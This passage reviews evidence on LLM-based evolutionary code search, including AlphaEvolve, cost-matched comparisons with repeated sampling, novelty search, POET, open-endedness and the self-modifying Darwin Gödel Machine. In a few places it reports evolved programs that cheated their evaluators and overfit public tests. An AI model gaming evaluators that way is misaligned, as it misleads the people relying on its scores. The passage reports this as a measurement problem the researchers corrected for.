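AlphaEvolve's program for R(4, 20) also started from circular graphs of this kind, but its scoring rewarded extending smaller graphs a little at a time. Yu started directly at 251 because that number suited the algebra. Random variation and selection still produced the final result, but only after a person had used mathematics to choose a very good place to search.

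Nagda and colleagues were unsure whether simply prompting a language model could find such graphs. Language models have improved quickly since then. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) reports that recent OpenAI models have solved many of Erdős's problems and that the company's Astra model has produced ten results on longstanding questions.

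### What happens during a run

It is hard to tell from a record score how the search reached it, so Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) collected complete logs of 121 runs for *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* They used four evolutionary systems and five language models, and each run had 100 rounds. The runs covered six mathematical tasks, including circle packing, and ten problems from programming competitions.

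The path from the starting program to the winner was short, typically six steps on the mathematical tasks and four on the competition problems. Most of the other proposals were dead ends, which is expected when a search can't predict which changes will work. More worryingly, about 30% of the lines the models added were identical to lines deleted earlier in the same lineage, and this share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs.

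Pelleriti and colleagues had a language model sort the changes into nine types and checked a sample of its labels against human judgments. The most common type was adjusting numerical settings, such as a step size or the number of random starts. Changes that altered the program's structure or made it faster were more likely to raise the score. Adding an outside software library had the highest odds of raising the score, but there were only 104 such changes, and the model's labels were least reliable for them.

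They then tested whether late progress on the mathematical tasks needed a language model. They took programs from the middle of a run and tuned their numerical settings with Bayesian optimization, leaving their structure unchanged. Each program got only 24 trials. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program equalled or beat the best program from the whole run. On one geometry problem, the run finished at 0.521, but an earlier program reached 0.886 after tuning.

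In the circle problem, the language model would, under this approach, invent a procedure for moving the centres, and an ordinary tuning program would then set its step size. The evidence is limited to fifteen comparisons, and the runs were far shorter than a large AlphaEvolve search. The tuning also started from programs that evolution had already improved. Still, a developer could run this check very cheaply to find out whether the later rounds are worth paying for.

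High scores did not always carry over to new tests either. Two of the four systems did worse on hidden tests for at least 30% of the competition problems checked, even though their public scores had risen. Selection had favoured programs that suited the public test cases.

Chance also affects the results. Pelleriti and colleagues took 36 prompts that had led to a new best score in a run and gave each one to a language model ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again. The new programs typically reached 76% of the original score, though part of that may come from the parent program, which was included in the prompt.

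### How Darwinian is it?

AlphaEvolve's language model has learned from a great deal of human code and is given the parent program and its score, so its changes are "not random character flips", as Georgiev and colleagues stress. Code evolution still counts as evolutionary search, because the variation doesn't have to be blind.

The model knows more in advance about some changes than others. Simonton's *v*, which measures how much someone already knows about an idea's usefulness, is close to 1 when the model switches from 36 grid places to 25, because simple arithmetic shows the score will rise. It is much lower when the model picks a new step size for moving the centres, because nobody can tell whether 0.01 will beat 0.02 without running the program. When the model wrote out R(3, 3) from memory, there was nothing left to search for. Recorded runs contain many changes like the new step size,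 so much of the variation may be nearly blind.

Inheritance also works differently than in biology. In search mode, a new program can start from the best packing that earlier programs found while running. This resembles Lamarck's theory more than Darwin's, because Lamarck held that parents pass on what they acquire during their lives. When a language model uses an error message to fix a fault, the process is closer to instruction than to selection.

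People choose the problem, write the evaluator and the starting program, and decide what advice to give the model. The Nikodym and Ramsey results show how much those choices matter. The Darwinian part begins when the model has no further basis for choosing one change over another. It then has to try several, and the evaluator determines which ones later programs can build on.

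## Does evolution beat repeated sampling at equal cost?

Independent sampling, in which a language model writes every program from scratch, uses shorter prompts than code evolution because they contain only the task description. Unlike evolution, it can also run all its requests at the same time. Evolution is worth running only if it raises the chance of success per attempt enough to make up for its longer prompts.

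### The price of an attempt

Suppose one independent sample solves the problem with probability 0.002. The chance that at least one of 1,000 samples solves it is

1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86.

If an evolved proposal costs six times as much as a sample, the same budget buys about 167 proposals. For an 86% chance that at least one succeeds, each proposal needs a success chance of about 0.012, six times that of a sample.

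Researchers usually give both methods the same number of attempts instead, which can reverse the result. Suppose evolution triples the chance that an attempt succeeds, from 0.002 to 0.006. With 167 attempts each, evolution finds a solution 63% of the time and repeated sampling 28%. But the money spent on evolution would have paid for 1,000 samples, which would find a solution 86% of the time.

This calculation assumes that all proposals are equally promising, but a search that builds on earlier successes should improve as it goes. How much that helps depends on how many steps the solution needs. Suppose each step has a 1 in 50 chance of appearing in any attempt. If one step is enough, both methods need 50 attempts on average, and evolution costs six times as much. If the solution needs a second step that builds on the first, a single sample must contain both, which takes 2,500 samples on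 average. A search that keeps the first step needs only 50 + 50 = 100 proposals on average, which cost as much as 600 samples. Evolution then costs about a quarter as much as repeated sampling, provided the evaluator gives credit for the first step.

The factor of six is realistic. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, calculated token use from the logs of 600 runs at IBM. An independent sample used between 4,100 and 6,000 tokens. A proposal used about 23,000 tokens with OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve, 27,000 with the EvoX harness and 34,000 with the AdaEvolve harness. Most of the difference comes from the prompts, which contain the parent program and part of the archive, both of which grow during a run. The harnesses also make extra calls to retry failures or adjust their own strategy. Comparing harnesses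 by number of proposals can also be unfair, since on one task AdaEvolve used 1.9 times as many tokens per proposal as the harness that used the fewest.

### Five tasks at equal cost

Oved and colleagues ran each of the three harnesses 40 times on each of five tasks, with 200 proposals per run and GPT-5 mini writing the programs. For comparison, they drew 8,000 independent samples per task. Two of the tasks were circle packing and the Heilbronn triangle problem, which involves placing points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. The other three were about computer systems: serving language models (PRISM), sending data to many destinations cheaply (Cloudcast) and scheduling transactions.

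The table shows evolution's best score divided by sampling's best score, so 1.00 is a tie. Each range covers the three harnesses. The last column comes from smaller repeats of the experiments with other language models.

| Task | GPT-5 mini, equal proposals | GPT-5 mini, equal tokens | Other model, equal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle | 1.31–1.33 | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
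| Circle packing | 1.02–1.04 | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Cloudcast | 1.02–1.06 | 0.99–1.05 | 1.53–1.59 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.03–1.04 | 1.02–1.04 | 1.15–1.25 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |
| PRISM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.06–1.15 (Gemini 2.5 Flash) |

With GPT-5 mini and the same number of tokens, evolution led repeated sampling by 5% or less on 12 of the 15 pairs of task and harness. It led by 23% to 28% on the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem. Oved and colleagues think that editing good programs keeps producing better ones for a long time on this problem, while on the other tasks a fresh sample is almost as good.

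The researchers describe evolution's advantage as often "an accounting artifact", but moving from equal proposals to equal tokens lowered the average ratio only from 1.09 to 1.07. Most of the leads were already small at equal proposals, once the researchers had removed programs that cheated the evaluators, including one that had given evolution a fivefold lead. Sampling gained little from its extra attempts because its results had levelled off. The last doubling of the number of samples added nothing on circle packing and 3.6% on Cloudcast, the largest gain among the five tasks.

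A few percent can also matter a lot. If an evolved packing scores 2.636 and leads by 4%, the best packing from repeated sampling scores about 2.53, roughly the same as a 5 by 5 grid of circles with one more in a gap. A ratio of scores doesn't show whether the losing method found a useful program.

Oved and colleagues also point out that the token range they compare favours sampling. The comparison has to stop when the 8,000 samples run out, at 28 to 48 million tokens. By then, evolution has used only about a fifth of its logged work, and its scores are still rising. They therefore regard evolution's measured leads as lower bounds.

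The results with Gemini 2.5 Flash further weaken the general conclusion. On Cloudcast, evolution nearly tied with repeated sampling when using the other model, but led by more than 50% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Its average lead with Gemini 2.5 Flash across the three systems tasks was 30%. The benefit of evolution depends on the model as well as the task, and nobody has yet explained why these two models differ so much.

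### Twenty dollars a problem

In an earlier comparison, *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) gave each method a budget of 20 dollars per problem on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. The evolutionary system was ShinkaEvolve, an open-source harness from Sakana AI. Risi works at Sakana AI, so a bias against its system is unlikely.

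Their two simple methods were independent sampling and sequential sampling. Sequential sampling had a language model write programs in batches of 20. For each batch after the first, the model was shown three programs picked at random from those in the previous batch that ran successfully. After ten batches, the process started again from scratch. All three methods used Gemini 2.5 models and the same task descriptions.

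| Problem | Goal | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | Higher | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn triangle | Higher | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Spheres touching a central one, 11 dimensions | Higher | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
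| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |

Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. Excluding the two problems on which all three methods found the same answer, ShinkaEvolve beat independent sampling on five problems and lost on two, while it beat sequential sampling on three and lost on four. Sequential sampling can therefore fairly be called "competitive", but the word somewhat overstates how well independent sampling did.

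The simple methods were also faster, taking one to three hours per problem compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because many of their programs can run in parallel.

ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, and results from a single run are unreliable. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony et al., 2026) examined how the ranking of OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve changes with the number and length of runs on the same five tasks. On Cloudcast, EvoX came last when each harness had one run and first when each had forty. On the Heilbronn problem, AdaEvolve led with one run, but EvoX overtook it with forty.

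The best way to divide a budget varied just as much. With a tenth of the full budget on PRISM, EvoX did best with four runs of 196 proposals, and OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22. Papers in this field normally report one to three runs of a fixed length, so when one harness beats another, the result may reflect the chosen run length more than the harness. The same doubt applies to the close results for ShinkaEvolve.

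### Changing the problem instead of the search

Gideoni and colleagues made their largest gain on the uncertainty inequality by changing the problem's formulation. The task is to find a function that minimizes a certain bound. The best bound before AlphaEvolve was 0.3523. AlphaEvolve and all three methods in the new comparison reached 0.3521 by adjusting a few coefficients of a sum of polynomials.

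The researchers then made the calculation more stable by rescaling the polynomials, and they allowed more polynomials in the sum. With this wider search space and another 20 dollars each, all three methods reached 0.3482. The reformulation improved the bound by 0.0039, about twenty times as much as the earlier searches had.

They also ran the test in reverse, limiting every circle in the packing problem to a radius of 0.1. All three methods ended at 2.514, so the limit determined the result regardless of the method.

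Prompts had a strong effect too. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing includes expert advice, such as placing circles at the corners and using a particular optimization library. ShinkaEvolve reached its best packing in all three runs with this prompt, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. The same advice lowered the results of independent sampling from 2.632 to 2.626 and of sequential sampling from 2.6359 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that ShinkaEvolve's developers wrote it to prevent mistakes that ShinkaEvolve in particular tends to make. When each method has its own prompt, differences in their results may therefore come from the prompts.

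### Does inheritance help?

A developer choosing a method needs to decide three things separately: whether to build on earlier programs, whether to choose those programs by score, and whether to keep many of them. People often cite these experiments for or against evolution as a whole, which treats the three decisions as one.

The first question, about inheritance, calls for a comparison between independent sampling and a search that differs from it as little as possible. *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) compares hill climbing, with 64 or 512 edits per round, with drawing the same number of edits, all to the original program. The tests covered three mathematical problems, with a different model of 20 to 32 billion weights on each and three runs per method.

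Building on the best program clearly did best on circle packing. Its best run reached 2.635983 after 14 rounds of 512 edits, slightly above AlphaEvolve's 2.635863, in under five hours on eight GPUs. It also did best on Erdős's minimum overlap problem, although repeated edits of the original program also had a high average. On sums and differences of sets, the methods did not differ significantly. Beck and colleagues counted model responses instead of tokens, but both methods' prompts contained just one program, so the amounts of compute were probably much closer than in the IBM comparison.

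Beck and colleagues describe this method in the text as "a simple evolutionary algorithm", although they call it a "better alternative" to evolution in the paper's subtitle. So when it beats a large harness, a small evolutionary search has beaten a large one. Only the comparison with independent sampling tests whether evolution helps, and in that comparison evolution won on two problems and tied on the third.

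The other experiments mostly gave similar results. In the $20 comparison, sequential sampling beat independent sampling on four problems, lost on two and tied on three. Sequential sampling scored 9% higher on the Heilbronn problem, where the IBM researchers also found the largest benefit. Gideoni and colleagues also compared methods on ten machine-learning competitions, with 24 hours for each. AIDE, a system that builds on its earlier solutions, beat independent sampling on eight of them.

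### Does selection help?

A search can build on earlier programs without favoring the better ones if it chooses them at random. Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, the largest study of the subject so far. They tested 30 harnesses on 12 model-problem pairs, using over 3.1 million model outputs. Their baseline was hill climbing, and one alternative chose the parent at random from all earlier programs in the run.

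The table compares average final scores on two of the three problems. Scores are normalized, and higher is better. "3B" means 3 billion weights.

| Model | Circle packing, best parent | Circle packing, random parent | Heilbronn, best parent | Heilbronn, random parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
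| gpt-oss 120B | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.70 |

Choosing the parent by score helped in every case but one, the smallest model on the Heilbronn problem, which made little progress with either method. On the third problem, the second autocorrelation inequality, choosing parents at random lowered the average by 0.4% to 1.4% for the three smaller models. Each figure for random parents comes from only five runs, but the direction is consistent. The rows don't rank the models fairly, because the largest model had 160 attempts per run, the 20B model 320 and the two small ones 1,600.

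Sequential sampling is a partial counterexample. It picks parents at random from the programs that ran without errors, yet it performed comparably to ShinkaEvolve, which selects by score. A likely reason is that it picks only from the latest batch and restarts often, so its parents are rarely very old or very bad. Gemini 2.5 Pro also writes better programs on average than the small models in the table, so a random choice does less harm. Selection seems to help most when the available programs differ greatly in quality.

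Evolutionary search also needs a reliable score. Gideoni and colleagues used several methods to design programs that make up to ten calls to a small language model to answer questions from a mathematics competition. Testing a design is expensive, so researchers usually run it on the 30 questions only three times. With so few trials, every search picked designs that had scored well by luck. Their accuracy fell by more than 10% on the next year's questions, compared with about 5% for asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. That vote also beat all the selected designs. When the researchers retested the most promising designs more thoroughly before choosing one, independent sampling found a design about as good as a vote over ten answers.

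### Do populations and archives help?

Gupta and colleagues started from hill climbing and added the parts of OpenEvolve one at a time. First, they let the harness choose parents from the best 10, 20 or 30 programs instead of only the best one. The top result was significantly better in one of 31 tests, which chance alone could explain.

They next let the harness occasionally pick a parent from the whole history. The strongest configuration overall picked from the history 20% of the time and otherwise edited the best program. On the Heilbronn problem, it raised the 20B model's average from 0.83 to 0.92, but it produced no similar gain on most other model-problem pairs.

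To compare harnesses across all 12 pairs, the researchers repeatedly drew five hill-climbing runs per pair at random and checked whether the harness had the better top result on at least seven pairs. The 20% configuration passed in 91% of these draws, but no harness had a statistically significant lead after correction for the number of harnesses tested. The complete OpenEvolve system, with islands, MAP-Elites and several programs in each prompt, passed in only 3% of draws, the worst result in the study. Budgets were equal in model outputs, so counting tokens would make OpenEvolve look even worse.

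Beck and colleagues tried similar additions on the minimum overlap problem. They drew parents from several top programs, added random or deliberately dissimilar ones, put several good programs in one prompt, and evolved 64 subpopulations separately before merging them. None of these additions significantly improved on keeping one program.

Both studies had few runs per setting, so they could have missed a modest benefit. They also used mathematical problems on which repeatedly improving a single solution works well. But the claim that islands and archives are necessary needs better evidence than these experiments provide.

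Gupta and colleagues did find one kind of population that helped. They started 12 runs with different harnesses and stopped the lowest-scoring ones at three checkpoints, leaving five, then two, then one. This used the same budget as five complete runs. It averaged 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for the best of five hill-climbing runs and 82.49% for one randomly chosen harness. It worked because a run's score at the halfway point predicted its final score well. The method selected among whole runs, and no run inherited programs from another.

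### Training the model while it searches

Beck and colleagues also used ES to train the model that writes the programs. Each round used 64 randomly altered copies of the model.

On circle packing, ES raised the programs' average score. Among the ES runs, however, the top score came with a learning rate of zero, where the copies still differed at random but the model never learned. Ordinary sampling from the model with its weights unchanged reached a higher top score, and hill climbing reached the highest.

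The average and best scores can move in opposite directions because ES rewards dependable programs. Suppose one model's packings always score 2.60, while another's usually score 2.40 but reach 2.636 once in a thousand attempts. The first model has a much better average, but only the second ever reaches 2.636. Beck and colleagues tried rewarding each copy for the best of its eight programs instead, and separately tried to keep the outputs varied, but neither change made ES the better method. These results are consistent with the success of ES on Countdown puzzles, where the goal was to raise the share of puzzles solved, which is an average.

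### The case for more elaborate systems

AlphaEvolve did worse on both test problems when evolution was turned off. This is direct evidence that inheritance helps, in line with most of the results above. The most natural defence of the systems' other components is that they save evaluations. ShinkaEvolve was designed to need few samples, and tokens are the wrong measure of cost when testing a program costs more than writing it.

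For example, if a sample costs 1 cent to write, a proposal costs 6 cents, and testing either one costs $5, the totals are $5.01 and $5.06. Evolution then breaks even if it raises the chance of success by just 1%. A testing price of $5 is realistic. According to Gideoni and colleagues, evaluating one of the programs that answer competition questions typically costs between $1 and $10.

The argument is sound, but ShinkaEvolve did not show the expected advantage when Gideoni and colleagues limited the number of programs instead of the spending. On ten difficult optimization problems, with 50 programs per method, both simple methods beat it on eight. They suggest that ShinkaEvolve wastes attempts on small edits where a complete rewrite would work better, or that its one-at-a-time search commits too early to a poor approach. On the nine mathematical problems, counting programs instead of dollars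 changed the comparison only slightly.

Harder problems and larger budgets may suit evolution better. AlphaEvolve found 593 spheres that touch a central one in 11 dimensions, while none of the 20-dollar methods got past 438. The gap has several possible causes, because AlphaEvolve's developers gave it more expert knowledge and probably a much larger budget, which they have not disclosed. On the minimum overlap problem, where lower is better, hill climbing reached 0.380898. The best published result that Beck and colleagues cite is 0.380876, from TTT-Discover, which combines a more elaborate search with training during the run. But TTT-Discover used a model with 120 billion weights, and hill climbing improved to 0.380882 when Beck and colleagues switched from one small model to another.

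Gupta and colleagues mention work by Tanveer in which a redesigned harness made up for a smaller language model and needed far fewer samples than OpenEvolve. If that result holds up, harness design can matter even though OpenEvolve's design did poorly. There is also contrary evidence from experiments with larger budgets. Gideoni and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Tsoukalas and others on finding proofs of open mathematical theorems, in which a very simple code-evolution system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at hundreds of dollars per experiment.

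## Open-ended search without a fixed goal

The searches described so far all maximize a score that someone chose in advance, such as the sum of the radii in a packing. Such a score can lead a search away from the answer. If the path out of a maze first leads away from the exit, a search that rewards robots for finishing near the exit will discard the ones that start along that path.

Open-ended search has no fixed goal. It rewards candidates for being new, or generates new problems as it runs. Some of its supporters claim that AI can't become generally superhuman without it.

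### A maze that misleads

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The robot could sense nearby walls and the direction of the exit. The usual score was based on the straight-line distance from the robot's final position to the exit, so a robot that finished in a dead end near the exit scored well.

Their alternative, *novelty search*, ignores the exit. A robot's score depends on how far it finished from the places where other robots finished:

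novelty = (*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₖ) / *k*

Here *d*₁ to *d*ₖ are the distances to the *k* nearest finishing points among robots in the current population and a stored list of earlier robots that were unusual when they appeared. The maze experiment used squared distances.

Suppose the exit is at (0, 10), *k* is 2, and three earlier robots finished in a dead end at (0, 7), (0, 8) and (1, 8). Robot A finishes at (1, 7), about 3.2 units from the exit, and robot B finishes at (6, 0), about 11.7 units from it. The usual score favours A. Novelty search instead uses the mean of the two smallest squared distances to earlier finishing points. These distances are 1 and 1 for A, which gives it a novelty of 1, and 85 and 89 for B, which gives it 87, so novelty search builds on B. Once robots have finished at (6, 0) and (7, 0), another at (6, 1) scores only 1.5, so the search then favours robots that finish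 elsewhere.

This is still evolutionary search, with novelty as the score. The table shows how many runs found a robot that reached the exit.

| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to exit | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | not tested |

In the medium maze, novelty search needed about a third as many evaluations as search that rewarded closeness to the exit. In the hard maze, rewarding closeness worked no better than choosing parents at random.

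The bottom row shows the method's main weakness, which is that it relied partly on the maze's outer walls. In the closed maze, robots soon ran out of new places to finish unless they learned to get past the obstacles. With the outer walls gone, a robot could earn a high novelty score by wandering to a new spot in the empty space outside.

The designer also has to decide which differences count. When Lehman and Stanley described each robot only by its distance from the exit, novelty search solved the hard maze in 11 of 40 runs, because it treated places equally far from the exit as the same, even if they were on opposite sides of it. The description can be detailed, though. Recording 200 positions along the robot's path instead of only the last one made no significant difference.

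A designer with a map could avoid the problem by scoring robots on their remaining distance along the corridors. The maze would then no longer be deceptive, and ordinary selection would probably solve it. Novelty search is most useful when the designer doesn't know which intermediate steps lead to the solution.

### Evolving the problems too

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method that evolves problems together with their solutions. Each agent controls a simulated two-legged walker and has its own obstacle course. POET trains the agents on their courses and makes new courses by slightly changing existing ones. It looks for challenging courses on which the agents' results differ widely. It also occasionally moves agents between courses.

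Moving an agent from one course to another can help when training gets stuck. Suppose a walker has learned to shuffle across flat ground, and its course now includes high steps. Lifting a leg makes it fall at first, so training keeps it shuffling in front of the first step. A walker trained on a course with low stumps already lifts its legs, so it can take over the course with the steps.

*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) reports that POET's agents eventually solved extremely hard courses that agents could not learn through direct optimization, which means training on the hard course alone. This supports the idea that some problems are easier to solve after solving other problems first. But POET generated these courses itself, through a series of changes that its own agents could keep up with, so the result doesn't show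 that it would solve a hard course chosen by someone else. The failure of direct training also applies only to the method and amount of training used.

POET is also limited to courses that can be described by the settings its designers chose. Hughes and colleagues expect progress to stop once the agents can handle every terrain those settings allow. *Enhanced POET* (2020), a follow-up, acknowledges that the original still had trouble balancing creativity against optimization.

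### Novel and learnable

Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind define open-endedness relative to an observer. A system is open-ended if the things it produces are both novel and learnable to that observer.

To make this precise, let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's expected error in predicting product number *T* after seeing the first *t* products. The definition has two conditions:

- **Novelty:** for any *t* and any later *T*, there is a still later product *T*′ with ℓ(*t*, *T*′) > ℓ(*t*, *T*). An observer who stops learning will always meet something harder to predict.
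- **Learnability:** if *t* < *t*′ < *T*, then ℓ(*t*′, *T*) < ℓ(*t*, *T*). Seeing more of the history always makes a given product easier to predict.

A student might find a good research laboratory open-ended if she follows its papers. Later papers surprise her more and more, but each makes better sense if she has read the earlier ones. A television showing random noise is not open-ended, because once she has learned the statistics of the noise, she has nothing more to learn. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new kinds of noise, she sees new things, but it still isn't open-ended because earlier channels don't help her predict the next one.

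Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. A system that designs aircraft may be open-ended for an engineering student, but a mouse can't learn from the designs and a far more advanced alien may find nothing new in them. The answer also depends on how long the observer watches. AdA, a DeepMind agent, learned to solve tasks drawn from 25 billion variants in a simulated 3D world. It kept acquiring new abilities for about a month of training before it began to level off.

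Taken literally, the definition makes a random walk open-ended forever. Suppose a marker on an endless line moves one step left or right at each toss of a coin. For an observer who has seen the first *t* positions, the best guess for position *T* is the last position seen, and the expected squared error is *T* − *t*. The path is novel because this error grows without limit as *T* increases, and it is learnable because the error for any given *T* shrinks as the observer sees more positions.

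Hughes and colleagues could reply that nobody cares where the marker is. They let the observer choose how to measure error and decide what is useful to learn about, and they count whatever the observer picks as interesting. This excludes the random walk for most observers, but only because those observers have already decided what interests them.

### Does superhuman AI need it?

Hughes and colleagues argue that superhuman AI must be capable of open-ended invention, since humanity accumulates knowledge and technology that way and superhuman AI must, by definition, outperform every human on a wide range of tasks. In their view, a model trained on a fixed dataset can't be open-ended to an observer who is able to learn that dataset, because the observer eventually finds nothing new in the model's output. They also argue that developers couldn't easily collect a dataset that teaches open-ended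 discovery, since people seldom record how ideas develop. They conclude that developers should combine language models with open-ended algorithms.

The argument's first step holds only if the wide range of tasks includes original research. A system that diagnosed known diseases, translated texts and drove cars better than any person would be superhuman at many tasks without endlessly producing new things. If research is included, the conclusion follows more easily, but it amounts to little more than the claim that a superhuman researcher must be able to do research.

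Learnability causes a different problem, because a superhuman system might make discoveries that no human could follow. Such a system would still be superhuman, but it would not be open-ended to human observers. Hughes and colleagues recognize this and argue that people should not build one. That is a good reason to want superhuman AI to be open-ended to humans, but it doesn't show that superhuman AI must be open-ended to them.

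Hughes and colleagues expected in 2024 that training ever larger models on existing data would soon bring diminishing returns. OpenAI models have since solved many of Erdős's problems, which weakens the case that new knowledge requires a separate open-ended algorithm. These results don't refute the prediction about existing data, because developers now also train such models by reinforcement learning.

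Even if the whole argument succeeds, it supports evolutionary search only modestly. Hughes and colleagues deliberately wrote a definition that doesn't require evolution, and one of their main examples is AlphaGo, which learned Go by playing against itself. They list evolutionary algorithms as one of four overlapping routes, alongside reinforcement learning, self-improvement and automatic task generation.

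### Who decides what is interesting?

Novelty is easy to produce. A program can print a different random number every second, and the robots outside the maze could always find another empty spot. An open-ended search therefore needs some source of judgement about which novelty is interesting.

*OMNI* (2023) proposes using language models to judge which tasks are interesting. Interestingness is very hard to define, but people's writing is full of judgements about what is worth doing, and models trained on that writing may have learned some of them. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) applies this idea to tasks written as computer code. A language model is shown a few related earlier tasks and proposes a new one. A model then compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and judges whether it is interestingly new.

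I think this is a good practical answer to the objection, since a language model would probably reject a task that differs from an old one only in the colour of the floor. But the standard still comes from outside the search, because the model learned it from people. The model may therefore reject an odd idea whose value nobody has yet recognized, and novelty search was meant to protect such ideas as stepping stones. The model is also a fallible evaluator, like any other, so selection may favour tasks that only sound interesting.

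### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change is beneficial. Such proofs are almost never possible in practice. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced proof with testing. Its system, the DGM, evolves *coding agents*, each consisting of a language model and a program that lets the model run commands and edit files. The language model stays fixed while the program evolves.

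1. Start an archive with one simple agent.
2. Choose a parent from the archive.
3. Have a separate language model read the logs of the parent's failures and suggest one improvement. The parent then makes this change to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. Test the new agent on 10 programming tasks, and on more if it does well enough.
5. Add it to the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent, and return to step 2.

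The chance of choosing an agent as a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + *e*^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

where *a* is the share of tasks it solves and *n* is the number of its working children. An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. One that solves only 40% but has no children gets about 0.27, so it is nearly three times as likely to become a parent.

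After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The SWE-bench scores are now mainly of historical interest, because OpenAI reported in February 2026 that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training and that many of the problems it audited had tests that reject correct solutions. The differences between versions of the DGM are still informative, since all of them used the same language model and were tested on the same flawed benchmark.

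The agents improved their own tools, for example by learning to replace part of a file instead of rewriting all of it. They also began to make several attempts at a task and have a language model pick the best, which is close to the existing method of independent sampling. Better agents cost more to run than the original, so some of the gain may come from spending more on each task.

The improvements did not always transfer. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the agent evolved on SWE-bench, it scored 59.5%, compared with 19.0% in the original agent. But the agent evolved on Polyglot raised the same model's Polyglot score only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

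### Removing the archive or the self-modification

Zhang, Hu and colleagues also tested reduced versions of the DGM. The Polyglot scores here come from a sample of 50 tasks.

| Version | SWE-bench (%) | Polyglot (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full DGM | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| No archive, builds on the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

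Without self-modification, evolution still produced about 60% of the gain. Letting improved agents write the later changes added the rest.

The version without an archive did very badly, but it also had no selection by score, so the search had to continue from the latest agent even if it was worse than its parent. The version that always builds on the best agent is a fairer test of keeping weaker agents as possible parents. It scored about ten points below the full DGM on SWE-bench and eight below on Polyglot, where eight points is four tasks out of 50. The full method averaged 40.7% over three Polyglot runs, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, but each reduced version has only one reported score.

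The family tree of the best SWE-bench agent is more direct evidence. Two of its ancestors scored lower than their parents, so hill climbing would have discarded them. Test noise may explain part of these drops, since a score of 40% on 60 tasks has a standard error of about six percentage points.

The versions also differed in cost. Zhang, Hu and colleagues estimate that one full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, while a run without self-modification or without the archive cost about $10,000. They reasonably argue that a method that keeps improving is worth more than one that stalls. But one full run cost enough to pay for two of the reduced runs, and restarting sometimes helps a stalled search. They also didn't compare the DGM with independent sampling, in which a model would write many separate improvements to the original agent. The experiments are good evidence that self-modification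 helped over the same number of rounds, but they don't show that it was the best use of the money.

### Successors in 2026

The DGM can't change the instructions it uses to look for improvements, and those instructions suit only coding. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts these instructions inside the program that the agent can rewrite, so the agent can change how it searches for improvements as well as how it does its task.

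This did about as well as the DGM on Polyglot. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues then tried two tasks outside coding: predicting whether a conference would accept a paper, and writing reward functions to train a simulated four-legged robot. The table gives median test scores from five runs.

| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DGM, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
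| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, fixed improvement method | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The original agent scored zero on paper decisions because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the improvement came from learning the required format. The version without an archive again had to build on its latest agent, however well that agent performed. The main achievement of hyperagents was to match the hand-adapted DGM without needing a person to adapt them. Their medians were higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

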